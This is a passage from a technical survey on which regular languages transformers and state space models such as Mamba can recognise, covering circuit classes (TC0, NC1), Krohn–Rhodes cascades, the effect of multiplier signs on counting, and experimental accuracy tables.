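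Larger formulas use the same pattern with longer blocks. A block for a formula is a sequence of permutations whose product is some cycle $\gamma$ of all five objects if the formula is true, and the identity if it is false. Renaming the five objects throughout a block turns $\gamma$ into any other such cycle, so we can make two blocks produce $\alpha$ and $\beta$. To invert a block, we invert each permutation and reverse their order. For a NOT gate, we multiply the last permutation by $\gamma^{-1}$, so the product becomes the identity if the formula was true and $\gamma^{-1}$ if it was false. We can then build OR gates from AND and NOT gates.

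Each AND gate uses two copies of each of its two blocks, so a circuit of depth $d$ gives a sequence of at most $4^d$ permutations. If $d = c\log_2 n$, this bound is $n^{2c}$, which is polynomial. The permutations are all even, so they belong to $A_5$, and each depends on at most one input bit. Translating the circuit's input into a sequence of permutations is therefore trivial, and a model that can multiply such sequences in $A_5$ can solve every problem in NC1. The $A_5$ word problem is also in NC1, so it is complete for NC1, meaning it is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. If it were in TC0, then TC0 and NC1 would be equal.

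The construction fails for solvable groups because taking commutators repeatedly eventually leaves only the identity. In $S_3$, the group of the token on a ring with a direction, every commutator is a rotation. Rotations commute, so a commutator of two commutators is always the identity, and the method can't nest one AND gate inside another. In $A_5$, the commutators generate a normal subgroup larger than the identity. Since $A_5$ is simple, that subgroup is all of $A_5$, so nesting can continue to any depth. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) states more generally that the word problem of every finite non-solvable group is complete for NC1.

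### Which regular languages a circuit class contains

In 1992, Barrington, Compton, Straubing and Thérien related the circuit complexity of a regular language to its syntactic monoid. If the monoid is solvable, its Krohn–Rhodes cascade can be turned into a constant-depth circuit. A reset needs only AND, OR and NOT gates, since a write at position $j$ determines the stored value if there is no write after $j$. A counter needs a gate that counts its inputs modulo a prime. Constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits that may also use these counting gates form the class ACC0, which lies inside TC0. If the monoid is not solvable, the language is complete for NC1.

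If TC0 is strictly smaller than NC1, it contains exactly the regular languages with solvable monoids. Otherwise, the two classes are equal and TC0 contains every regular language.

For AC0, the theorem needs no conjecture. A regular language is in AC0 when the strings of any one length produce no nontrivial group, the condition we met when decomposing languages. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* equates the regular languages in AC0 with the aperiodic ones. This is correct for word problems, because the identity is an input symbol and can pad strings to the same length, but not for regular languages in general. The running example, "the number of a's after the last b is even", is in AC0 although its monoid contains $\mathbb{Z}_2$.

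#### The limit for transformers

Liu and colleagues combine the two halves of the circuit argument in their Theorem 4. If an automaton's transition monoid is not solvable, then no transformer with log precision, depth independent of $T$ and width polynomial in $T$ can simulate it for large enough $T$, unless TC0 equals NC1. An appendix restates the theorem for fixed precision, but the proof there covers log precision.

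Proving failure at every "large enough" length requires a slightly stronger assumption than the usual conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. That conjecture implies that every family of TC0 circuits for the $A_5$ word problem fails at infinitely many lengths, but a family might still succeed at infinitely many others. *Ceiling of a Task* therefore explicitly assumes that every such family fails at all sufficiently large lengths. The usual conjecture is enough to rule out a single network that works at every length, because such a network cannot fail at even one.

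One might hope that the hard inputs are rare, so that a transformer could still be right on nearly all sequences. For a group, a short argument rules this out. Given $g_1, g_2, \ldots, g_n$, choose random group elements $r_1, \ldots, r_n$ and form the sequence

$$g_1 r_1,\quad r_1^{-1} g_2 r_2,\quad \ldots,\quad r_{n-1}^{-1} g_n r_n.$$

This sequence is uniformly random, whatever the original elements were. Its product is $g_1 g_2 \cdots g_n r_n$, so multiplying by $r_n^{-1}$ recovers the answer. A model that is right on 90 percent of random sequences would therefore be right with probability 0.9 on any particular sequence. Taking the most common answer over many repetitions would make errors negligible, and these extra steps fit in TC0. *Ceiling of a Task* proves, under its stronger assumption, that the $A_5$ word problem is hard on uniformly random sequences.

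These results don't limit what a transformer can do at a fixed length. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers on strings of 100 symbols, and the best runs exceeded 99 percent accuracy even for $A_5$ and $S_5$. In theory, seven layers are enough at that length, since the doubling construction needs $\lceil\log_2 T\rceil$ layers for a string of length $T$.

### Is TC0 smaller than NC1?

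Whether TC0 and NC1 differ was still an open question in early December 2026, although AI had settled many other problems in complexity theory that autumn. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of results as of October 7, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, but none is about TC0 and NC1. A November paper on state tracking, *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026), still treats the separation of the two classes as a conjecture.

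Anthropic's proof in November that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, does not directly help separate TC0 from NC1. It concerns circuits that add and multiply, which may be much weaker than circuits that work on bits. Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof provides no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes. P ≠ NP also remains open, and his *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that proving it would require showing, among other things, that every possible set of neural network weights fails on some problem. Separating TC0 from NC1 requires the same kind of proof, but only for circuits of constant depth.

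The known lower bounds are close in form to one that would separate TC0 from NC1. Any constant-depth circuit of threshold gates, which generalise majority gates, needs roughly $n^{1 + c^{-d}}$ wires to compute parity, where $d$ is the depth and $c$ is about 2.41. Chen and Tell proved in 2019 that if a bound of the same form held for an NC1-complete problem for every $c$ above 1, it would separate the two classes. As of August 2026, nobody had published an improvement on 2.41 for parity or any NC1-complete problem.

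If TC0 turned out to equal NC1, the circuit argument would no longer exclude any regular language. This equality alone would not give us a transformer for $A_5$, because TC0 is only an upper bound on what these transformers compute.

### Hard attention as a cascade of resets

The algebraic argument gives exact answers for unique hard attention. In *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023) study transformers with this kind of attention and strict masking, which lets each position attend only to positions on one side of it and not to itself. They prove that, without position encodings, these transformers recognise exactly the star-free languages, which are the languages definable in linear temporal logic. Their proof uses Boolean RASP, a small programming language, as an intermediate step between transformers and the logic.

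If every head attends only to the left and breaks ties by choosing the rightmost position, cascades of resets give a direct proof in both directions. Suppose we read the transformer's answer at an end marker placed after the string.

#### From resets to attention

A star-free language has an aperiodic syntactic monoid, so by the Krohn–Rhodes theorem some cascade of resets recognises it. Each reset becomes one attention layer that copies the latest write, as in the previous section. Here the layer needs no position encoding, because the tie-breaking rule selects the rightmost write.

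Strict masking also solves the timing problem from the previous section, because a head that can't see its own position finds the states that earlier levels had before the current symbol. For $(ab)^*$, level 1 stores the last symbol and level 2 records an error when a symbol repeats. On the string abba, the two layers compute:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | End marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | a | b | b | a | |
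| Layer 1: previous symbol | b (start value) | a | b | b | a |
| Instruction for the error bit | keep | keep | set | keep | |
| Layer 2: error so far | no | no | no | yes | yes |

The transformer rejects the string because of the error at position 3.

#### From attention to resets

For the other direction, we have to show that such a transformer is always a cascade of resets. Without position encodings, only finitely many vectors can occur, however precise the numbers are. Each layer's output depends on the vector at the current position and the vector that the head selected. With two input symbols and one head per layer, there are at most 2 × 3 = 6 possible vectors after the first layer, counting the case in which there is nothing to attend to, and 6 × 7 = 42 after the second. (The end marker can have its own vector, but no later position attends to it.)

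Suppose that, for a given query, $u$ and $v$ both score 2 and $w$ scores 1. The head returns whichever of $u$ and $v$ occurred last, or $w$ if neither has occurred. One reset can store which of $u$ and $v$ occurred last, and another can record whether $w$ has occurred. Together they determine the head's output. We need such resets for each query and each score, but there are finitely many of both, and all the resets can run in parallel.

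Each layer is therefore a level of resets whose input depends on the symbol and on the states of earlier levels. The stacked layers form a cascade of resets, which has an aperiodic transition monoid, so the transformer's language is star-free.

These transformers therefore cannot recognise parity or the running example, because both languages have syntactic monoids that contain $\mathbb{Z}_2$. The proof does not rely on any assumption about circuit classes.

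#### What position encodings add

A transformer can express the running example if its position encoding marks each position as odd or even, as in the one-layer solution given earlier. The encoding in effect enlarges the alphabet by pairing each symbol with its position's remainder modulo 2, and the language is star-free over the new symbols.

The same trick works for every regular language in AC0. Barrington and his coauthors showed that first-order logic with order can define these languages if it can also refer to the remainders of positions modulo fixed numbers. Unique hard attention recognizes only languages in AC0 under any position encoding, so if we can choose the encoding, the regular languages it recognizes are exactly those in AC0. If we add a third symbol c to the running example that leaves the state unchanged, the language is no longer in AC0, and unique hard attention can't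 recognize it with any position encoding.

### Leftmost ties and fixed precision

Choosing the leftmost position in a tie makes the transformer weaker. In the example with $u$, $v$ and $w$, the head now returns whichever of $u$ and $v$ occurred first, and that choice never changes afterwards. The reset becomes a write-once memory, which we can build from copies of $U_1$, with one bit recording that a write has happened and further bits recording what was written. By Stiffler's refinement of the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, a cascade of such memories has an R-trivial monoid. Conversely, a head can implement $U_1$ by looking for a 0, whichever way it breaks ties. These transformers therefore express exactly the R-trivial languages, a result that *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* credits to Jerad and colleagues (2025).

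The end marker matters here because a transformer whose output was taken at the last symbol would have direct access to that symbol. It could then recognise the language of strings that end in b, which is not R-trivial.

Li and Cotterell proved that softmax attention at fixed precision leads to the same class. For a given query, the denominator of the attention weights is a sum of exponentials, so it never decreases as the string grows. Once it is large enough, every weight rounds to zero and stays there. Until then, only a limited number of positions have contributed to it, and the output depends on how often each vector has occurred among them. These counts never go down, so a machine that tracks them never returns to a state it has left. This reasoning assumes that the order of summation does not affect the result, which is false for ordinary floating-point addition.

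The table below lists the classes. Unless otherwise stated, the rows for unique hard attention and for softmax at fixed or mixed precision assume no position encodings. "Exact" means that the transformers recognise all the regular languages in the class and no others.

| Attention | Precision | Regular languages | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique hard, leftmost ties | Any | R-trivial | Exact |
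| Unique hard, rightmost ties | Any | Star-free | Exact |
| Unique hard, any position encoding | Any | Those in AC0 | Exact |
| Softmax | Fixed | R-trivial | Exact if the order of summation has no effect |
| Softmax | Mixed | Those in C-RASP, a proper subset of the star-free languages | Exact |
| Softmax | Log | Solvable | Upper bound, conditional on TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Averaging hard | Log | Solvable | Exact, conditional on TC0 ≠ NC1 |

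In the last row, only the upper bound is conditional, because the construction for solvable monoids in the previous section assumes nothing about circuits.

### Getting past the limits

The circuit argument applies only if the number of sequential steps stays constant as the string grows. Transformers whose depth grows with $\log T$ can recognise every regular language. Liu and colleagues' doubling construction does this, and *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* also credits Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) with the result. Going from 1,000 symbols to a million takes only ten more layers. A circuit for such a transformer has logarithmic depth and majority gates, so it can do everything an NC1 circuit can.

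Intermediate reasoning steps have a similar effect without changing the network. For the $S_5$ word problem, the model can write down the product so far after each permutation. Each step then only has to combine the last product with the next permutation, which takes a lookup table with 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries. The number of steps is proportional to the length of the string, and *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* cites a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) that this many steps suffice for every regular language. A constant number of steps would not help, because a constant number of passes through a constant-depth network still gives constant total depth.

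The price of writing out each state is speed, since a million permutations take a million steps one after another.

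## State space models with non-negative diagonal transitions

An attention head finds the last write by looking back through the string. A state space model cannot look back, so it has to carry the written value forward in its hidden state. In Mamba, the SSM that Gu and Dao introduced in 2023, each coordinate of the hidden state has its own update:

$$h_t = \alpha(x_t)\,h_{t-1} + \beta(x_t).$$

The layer computes the multiplier $\alpha$ and the shift $\beta$ from the current input $x_t$. The coordinates do not interact until the position-wise network that follows, so the matrix $A$ of the general SSM update is diagonal. Mamba computes $\alpha$ as an exponential, which is never negative.

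In *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024), Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn surveyed the SSMs of the time and found that every model with input-dependent multipliers kept them non-negative. They proved that, at finite precision, such models can recognise a regular language if and only if it is star-free. In Krohn–Rhodes terms, these models can implement every cascade of resets but no modular counter.

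### Resets and cascades

A multiplier of 0 erases the old value, and a multiplier of 1 keeps it. One coordinate is therefore enough for a flip-flop:

| Input | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 1 | 0 |
| Set to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set to 1 | 0 | 1 |

To simulate a reset with more values, the layer stores the current value in binary, with one coordinate per bit. Unlike the attention head that simulates the same reset, it needs no position encoding, and its weights and precision do not have to grow with the length of the string.

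The proof allows the multiplier to be any function of the input, while Mamba's multiplier is an exponential that lies strictly between 0 and 1. Rounding makes this difference harmless. In 32-bit arithmetic, a multiplier of $1 - 10^{-9}$ rounds to 1, and a multiplier of $10^{-9}$ acts as 0 when the old and new values are both 1, because adding $10^{-9}$ to 1 gives 1.

In a cascade, level 2 needs the state that level 1 had before the current symbol. Sarrof and colleagues recover it with an extra layer between the two levels. This layer has one coordinate for each state of level 1. At every step it multiplies all the coordinates by 1/4 and adds 1 to the coordinate of the current state. One step after a state occurs, its coordinate is between 1/4 and 1/3 if a different state has replaced it. After two or more steps without that state, its coordinate is at most 1/12. A fixed number of bits is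 enough to distinguish these ranges. A multiplier of 1/2 would not work, because the two ranges would meet at 1/2.

For $(ab)^*$, level 1 only stores the last symbol, so the extra layer can read the symbols directly and replace level 1. On the string abba, with starting values of 0 for a and 1 for b, the two layers compute:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | a | b | b | a |
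| Layer 1: coordinate of the other symbol | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 81/256 |
| Previous symbol | b (start value) | a | b | b |
| Layer 2: error so far | no | no | yes | yes |

At position 3, the coordinate for a is below 1/12, so the previous symbol was b and the new b is an error.

A cascade of $k$ resets takes $2k-1$ layers. Mamba may need fewer, because each of its layers contains a short convolution that mixes the current input with the few before it. By the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, each star-free language can be recognised by a cascade of resets, so a single network of this kind can recognise the language on strings of every length.

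Alsmann, Noori and Lange (2026) give another proof in *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* by translating temporal logic formulas into SSMs one operator at a time. The important operator is "since", where "$\varphi$ since $\psi$" is true if $\psi$ is true now, or if $\varphi$ is true now and the whole formula was true one step earlier. This is a flip-flop in which $\psi$ sets the bit to 1, $\varphi$ without $\psi$ keeps it, and the absence of both sets it to 0. In this construction, the number of layers depends on how deeply the formula nests its operators.

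At fixed precision, softmax transformers without position encodings recognise only the R-trivial languages, so these SSMs are strictly more expressive. For example, a single flip-flop can recognise the language of strings that end in b, which is not R-trivial.

### Why the state cannot alternate

Multiplying by a non-negative number and adding a shift preserves order, so if $z \le z'$, then $\alpha z + \beta \le \alpha z' + \beta$. If a coordinate of the first layer rises from $h_0$ to $h_1$ when it reads an a, applying the update to both values gives $h_2 \ge h_1$, then $h_3 \ge h_2$, and so on. On a run of a's, each coordinate therefore moves in one direction or stays where it is. If $\alpha < 1$, it approaches $\beta/(1-\alpha)$. If $\alpha = 1$, it changes by $\beta$ at every step. If $\alpha > 1$, it moves away from $\beta/(1-\alpha)$ exponentially fast unless it starts there.

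The position-wise network could still combine several such coordinates into an output that rises and falls, so Sarrof and colleagues follow the values through normalisation. Coordinates that go to infinity do so at steady relative rates, so the vector's direction converges. For example, $(t,\, 2t+3)$ approaches the direction $(1, 2)$. The layer's output therefore converges too, and with a fixed number of fractional bits it eventually stops changing. From then on the second layer receives the same input at every step, and the same argument applies to it and to each layer above.

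After a long enough run of 1s, the network gives the same answer whether the run has $n$ or $n+1$ symbols. Parity requires opposite answers, so no such network can recognise it. The same argument excludes every other language that is not star-free. Each of these has strings $u$, $v$ and $w$ for which whether $uv^nw$ is in the language keeps changing periodically as $n$ grows. The published proof describes the change as depending on whether $n$ is even, which is wrong for languages that count modulo 3. The conclusion still holds because convergence rules out every period greater than 1.

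Nowak and colleagues give a shorter proof for floating-point numbers that doesn't need to follow the values through normalisation. Rounding preserves order and there are finitely many values, so a coordinate that moves in one direction eventually stops, which makes its monoid aperiodic. A layer combines its coordinates side by side, and stacking layers gives a submonoid of a wreath product. Both operations preserve aperiodicity, as does division, so the syntactic monoid of the network's language is also aperiodic.

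### The running example

The cascade for "the number of a's after the last b is even" has a counter $p$ at level 1 and a reset $q$ at level 2. The reset still works in Mamba. Its layer uses $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ for an a, and $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = p$ for a b. The counter does not work, as a run of a's shows. The table starts three possible updates at 0 and, in the first of them, rounds to three binary places:

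| Number of a's | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required $p$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $\alpha = 1/2,\ \beta = 1$ | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.875 | 2 | 2 |
| $\alpha = 1,\ \beta = 1$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| $\alpha = 2,\ \beta = 1$ | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 | 63 |

The first update produces the same value after five a's as after six. The other two keep producing new values, but a fixed network would have to turn those values into an output that alternates forever.

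It can, however, do so up to a limit. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$ for an a and $\alpha = \beta = 0$ for a b, one coordinate stores the number of a's since the last b. A lookup table in the position-wise network can then give the parity of every count up to, say, 20. This network fails only when more than 20 a's follow the last b. If a and b are equally likely at each position, this happens in about one string in two million, so a test on random strings would almost certainly miss the failure. Ordinary parity is easier to test because its count never returns to zero, so any string with more than 20 ones exceeds the table's range.

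### What the theorem assumes

Sarrof and colleagues fix the number of fractional bits but do not limit the size of the integer part. Limiting the integer part too would not change the result for regular languages, because the construction uses only bounded values. The impossibility proof needs arithmetic that preserves order, and Nowak and colleagues show that the proof fails for integers that wrap around. In *Bridging Expressivity and Scalability with Adaptive Unitary SSMs*, Karuvally, Keller and colleagues (2025) expect similar limits at log precision but do not prove them.

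The construction also needs multipliers that depend on the input. The earlier model S4 uses the same matrix for every symbol, so it cannot erase its state at a write and keep it at other symbols. Alsmann and colleagues conjecture that models of this type cannot express "since".

State space models that allow negative or complex multipliers can use them to count positions. For example, a coordinate that starts at 1 and is multiplied by −1 at every step shows whether the position is even or odd. Such a model can therefore recognise $(aa)^*$, the strings of a's with even length, which Mamba cannot.

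These networks still cannot recognize parity, which depends on the number of 1s rather than the number of positions. Suppose a coordinate multiplies by −1 at every step and adds 1 for each symbol 1. After $T$ copies of the string 10, its value is $-T$. All the 1s are at odd positions, so they contribute with the same sign, and the value does not alternate from one copy to the next. Sarrof and colleagues extend this argument to complex multipliers whose angles are rational numbers of degrees. For any such network, there is a positive integer $W$ for which the $W$th power of every multiplier is real and non-negative. They repeatedly feed the network a 1 followed by $W-1$ zeros. If we look at the state only every $W$ steps, the multipliers are effectively non-negative, so the earlier proof applies.

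A network with both kinds of layer can recognise the running example in the same way as the one-layer transformer described earlier. One layer tracks whether the position is odd or even, and the next copies this bit at each b. Alsmann and colleagues prove that such mixed networks recognise every regular language in AC0, though they know of no such network in practical use.

### Counting and bounded nesting

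These models can count without limit even though they cannot count modulo 2. A coordinate with $\alpha = 1$ can be used to recognise $a^nb^n$ by adding 1 for each a and subtracting 1 for each b. The network only needs to determine whether the result $h$ is positive, negative or zero, which it can do from the signs of $h+1$ and $h-1$. Normalisation does not change these signs. Sarrof and colleagues use such counters to recognise $a^nb^nc^n$, correctly nested brackets of one type, and several similar languages. None of these languages is regular, and the counters need numbers that grow with the input.

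The language of balanced brackets with several bracket types and nesting depth at most $D$ is regular and star-free. The general cascade would be large, but two layers are enough. The first layer counts the current depth. For each depth, the second layer has a reset that stores the last bracket at that depth. After "( [ ]", for example, the current depth is 1 and the last bracket at that depth is "(", so the only closing bracket that can come next is ")". With $K$ types of bracket, the width is of order $D\log K$, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

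### Experiments with Mamba

Sarrof and colleagues trained Mamba to predict, after each symbol, which symbols could come next. They counted a string as correct only if Mamba got every prediction right.

The first test used a flip-flop language in which each instruction to write, read or ignore is followed by a bit, and the bit after a "read" must match the last one written. A one-layer Mamba reached zero error after about 1,400 training steps, even on test strings with much longer gaps between writes and reads than the training strings. In earlier experiments on the same data, transformers still made occasional mistakes after 10,000 steps.

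The second test covered 27 languages from Bhattamishra and colleagues (2020): 11 star-free languages, 7 other regular languages and 9 that require unlimited counting. The training sets typically had 10,000 strings of up to 50 symbols. The table gives the percentage of test strings each model got right. The Mamba results come from the best of three models with one, two or three layers, and the transformer results come from the 2020 study.

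| Language | Type | Mamba, 1–50 | Mamba, 51–100 | Transformer, 1–50 | Transformer, 51–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bracket type, depth at most 2 | Star-free | 100 | 100 | 74.6 | 3.1 |
| One bracket type, depth at most 12 | Star-free | 99.99 | 99.85 | 95.2 | 1.5 |
| Strings of 0s, 1s and 2s with at least one 0 and no 1 after the last 0 | Star-free | 100 | 100 | 100 | 68.7 |
| Parity | Regular, not star-free | 91.2 | 16.7 | 68.7 | 0 |
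| $(aa)^*$ | Regular, not star-free | 4.2 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| No odd run of 1s just before an odd run of 0s | Regular, not star-free | 60.9 | 29.4 | 75.4 | 10.8 |
| One bracket type, any depth | Counting | 100 | 62.6 | 100 | 100 |
| $a^nb^nc^n$ | Counting | 100 | 7.6 | 100 | 100 |

Mamba scored at least 99.8 percent on the longer strings for all 11 star-free languages and less than 30 percent for each of the other 7 regular languages. Using as many as 12 layers made little difference for the languages it failed to learn. Among those seven, its best result on longer strings was for the language about odd runs, possibly because the count restarts with each run, as in the running example, so many long strings never require a large count.

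The transformers did better on the counting languages, scoring at least 93 percent on strings of 101 to 150 symbols, while none of the Mamba models exceeded 15 percent. Sarrof and colleagues suggest that Mamba generalises less well here because its counters reach values larger than any seen in training, which does not happen with its resets.

The third test used eight types of bracket nested up to ten deep. A two-layer Mamba trained on strings of up to 700 symbols was almost perfect on strings of 700 to 1,400.

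### Later models

These results apply to the models of 2024, and later designs have removed the restriction on the multipliers. Karuvally and colleagues alternate Mamba layers with layers that have complex multipliers, which adds counters to Mamba's resets. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, use complex multipliers in Mamba itself and cite Mamba's earlier failure on parity as a reason. The previous version, Mamba-2, kept its multipliers between 0 and 1 and is still part of some large hybrid models.

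*Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) tests which change matters, using accuracy scaled so that guessing scores about zero. Multiplying by a complex number rotates the state, and in Mamba-3 the angle of rotation depends on the input.

| Model | Parity | Counting modulo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 3.9 | 0.04 |
| Mamba-3 without rotation | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Mamba-3 with the same rotation for every input | 4.1 | 0.9 |
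| Mamba-3 | 100 | 95.3 |

Counting symbols therefore required both rotation and an angle that depends on the input, as the theory predicts.

### The circuit bound

The monotonicity argument no longer applies once multipliers can be negative or complex. A weaker limit remains, which Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, prove with circuits. Writing out the recurrence from a starting state of zero gives

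$$h_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \Bigl(\,\prod_{k=j+1}^{t} A(x_k)\Bigr) B(x_j),$$

with later matrices on the left in each product. If the matrices are diagonal, each product is an ordinary product of numbers in every coordinate. TC0 circuits can multiply and add long lists of numbers at log precision, so they can simulate the layer and any fixed number of such layers. In S4, where the matrix is the same at every step, the product is a power of that matrix, and TC0 circuits can compute this too. Neither kind of model can therefore solve the $S_5$ word problem on inputs of every length, unless TC0 equals NC1. *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (2024) gives the same limit for numbers with polynomially many bits.

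For Mamba at fixed precision, this bound is much weaker than the one from monotonicity, since it does not exclude parity or any other language with a solvable monoid, and it relies on a conjecture. But the circuit proof does not depend on the sign of the multipliers, so it also covers diagonal models with negative multipliers, and Karuvally and colleagues apply it to complex ones. The proof assumes that the written-out sum gives the same result as updating the state step by step, but rounding can make the two differ.

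Merrill and colleagues also trained models on the word problems of three groups with 60 elements each: $A_5$, the counter $\mathbb{Z}_{60}$, and $A_4 \times \mathbb{Z}_5$, which is solvable but not commutative. For each sequence length, they looked for the smallest number of layers that gave more than 90 percent accuracy. A general recurrent network needed only one layer for all three groups. S4, Mamba and transformers needed more layers as the sequences grew for $A_5$ and $A_4 \times \mathbb{Z}_5$.

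The circuit bound predicts the result for $A_5$ but not the one for $A_4 \times \mathbb{Z}_5$, whose word problem is in TC0. Merrill and colleagues could not tell whether the models could not express a solution or only failed to learn one. For Mamba, the theorem of Sarrof and colleagues shows that the models cannot express one that works at every length, since no Mamba network at fixed precision does so for any nontrivial group. For transformers, the construction with averaging hard attention and log precision shows that a solution exists for solvable groups, so the difficulty may lie in training.

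## State space models and linear RNNs that can count and permute

Mamba cannot count modulo 2 because its multipliers are never negative. Later models relax this restriction, and their added abilities depend on the transition matrix $A(x_t)$. A diagonal matrix with negative entries lets a model count modulo 2, and one with complex entries lets it count modulo any number. A matrix that mixes coordinates can permute objects, so it can also implement groups such as $A_5$, which no combination of counters can implement. All models with such a linear update are called linear recurrent neural networks, or linear RNNs.

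### Negative multipliers

A coordinate can track parity by changing sign at each symbol 1. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, made this possible in Mamba by replacing its multiplier $s$, which lies between 0 and 1, with $2s - 1$, which lies between −1 and 1.

They also proved that parity requires a change of this kind: at least one layer must have a transition matrix with a negative or non-real eigenvalue. An eigenvalue is a number by which a matrix scales some nonzero vector, so the eigenvalues of a diagonal matrix are its multipliers. The proof also covers non-diagonal matrices, but it assumes exact multiplication.

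With negative multipliers, one coordinate is enough for the running example, "the number of a's after the last b is even". It starts at 1, an a replaces $h$ with $-h$, and a b replaces $h$ with 1. On the string aababaaa it takes these values:

| Symbol | start | a | a | b | a | b | a | a | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h$ | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The final value is −1, which stands for "odd", so the network rejects the string. The cascade for this language has two levels, because a permutation automaton cannot overwrite its state and a reset cannot switch it. The update $\alpha h + \beta$ can do both, so one layer replaces both levels. On the values 1 and −1, the four maps of the transition monoid are $h$, $-h$, 1 and −1.

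Two layers with sign changes can count modulo 4 like a two-digit binary counter. Layer 1 changes sign at every 1 in the input, and layer 2 changes sign only when layer 1 returns from −1 to 1, which corresponds to a carry.

No number of diagonal layers with real multipliers can count modulo 3. On a long run of the same symbol, each coordinate of layer 1 eventually alternates between at most two values. The input to layer 2 then repeats every two steps, so layer 2's values eventually repeat every four steps. After $L$ layers the period divides $2^L$, but a counter modulo 3 has period 3. Grazzi and colleagues generalize this to non-diagonal matrices, proving that unless $m$ is a power of two, counting modulo $m$ requires some product of transition matrices to have a non-real eigenvalue.

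### Complex multipliers

Multiplying a complex number by $e^{2\pi i/m}$ rotates it by $1/m$ of a full turn, so $m$ such multiplications bring it back to where it started. Karuvally and colleagues use this to count modulo $m$ in their adaptive unitary SSM (AUSSM), whose multipliers have absolute value 1 and an angle that depends on the input. Every finite commutative group is a product of counters, so a single layer can track any such group with one coordinate for each counter.

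Rounding limits how long this works, because most rotations have no exact floating-point representation. (Multiplication by 1, −1, $i$ or $-i$ is exact.) Karuvally and colleagues estimate that the states of a counter modulo $k$ could begin to overlap after about

$$\frac{\pi}{\sqrt{5}\,u\,k}$$

steps, where $u$ is the largest relative error of a single rounding. In 64-bit arithmetic, a counter modulo a million would last for more than 12 billion steps. By the same formula, a counter modulo 60 in 32-bit arithmetic would last for about 390,000.

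#### The hybrid with Mamba

An AUSSM layer cannot implement a reset, because its multipliers keep any two states the same distance apart, so no input can send both to the same state. Mamba layers can reset but cannot count. Karuvally and colleagues therefore alternate the two types of layer. By the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, a cascade of resets and counters modulo primes can simulate every solvable automaton, so at log precision the hybrid recognises every regular language with a solvable syntactic monoid. A layer that the cascade does not need can pass its input through unchanged.

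The hybrid handles the running example in two layers. An AUSSM layer counts the a's modulo 2, and a Mamba layer copies the count at each b. A single diagonal layer would be enough if it allowed both rotations and a multiplier of 0. Complex multipliers in Mamba are therefore enough for the solvable languages, as Sarrof and colleagues had proved. However, they did not train well in the hybrid paper's tests.

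Karuvally and colleagues trained models on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested them on sequences of up to 256. In the table, a score of 1 means perfect accuracy and 0 means accuracy no better than random guessing. In the cycle navigation task, the model has to track a position on a ring.

| Model | Parity | Cycle navigation | Modular arithmetic without brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.13 |
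| Mamba, multipliers from −1 to 1 | 1.0 | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| Mamba, complex multipliers | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| AUSSM | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.48 |
| AUSSM and Mamba hybrid | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.53 |

Complex Mamba's poor results probably come from how it computes its multipliers, because Mamba-3 also has complex multipliers yet learned parity in the tests described earlier. The additions and multiplications in modular arithmetic generate solvable groups, so the hybrid can express the task, but training found only a partial solution.

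### How many diagonal layers a solvable group needs

Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking*, give the exact number of layers for diagonal SSMs with complex multipliers that depend on the input. At finite precision, $k$ layers can track a group $G$ if and only if there is a chain of subgroups

$$\{e\} = G_0 \trianglelefteq G_1 \trianglelefteq \cdots \trianglelefteq G_k = G$$

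in which each subgroup is normal in the next and every quotient $G_{i+1}/G_i$ is commutative.

The smallest number of layers, $k$, is the number of steps needed to reach the identity when each step replaces the group with the subgroup that its commutators generate. $\mathbb{Z}_{60}$ is commutative and needs one layer. $S_3$ needs two, because its commutators are rotations, which commute with each other. $S_4$ needs three. The commutators of $A_5$ generate all of $A_5$ again, so the process never reaches the identity, and no diagonal SSM of any depth can track $A_5$ at finite precision. Unlike the circuit argument, this proof does not assume that TC0 and NC1 differ.

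Krohn–Rhodes complexity does not predict how many layers a diagonal SSM needs for a given group. All nontrivial groups have complexity 1, but $\mathbb{Z}_2$, $S_3$ and $S_4$ need one, two and three layers respectively. This contradicts *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025), which describes the depth of a diagonal SSM as proportional to the Krohn–Rhodes complexity of the group.

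#### Why one layer tracks only commutative groups

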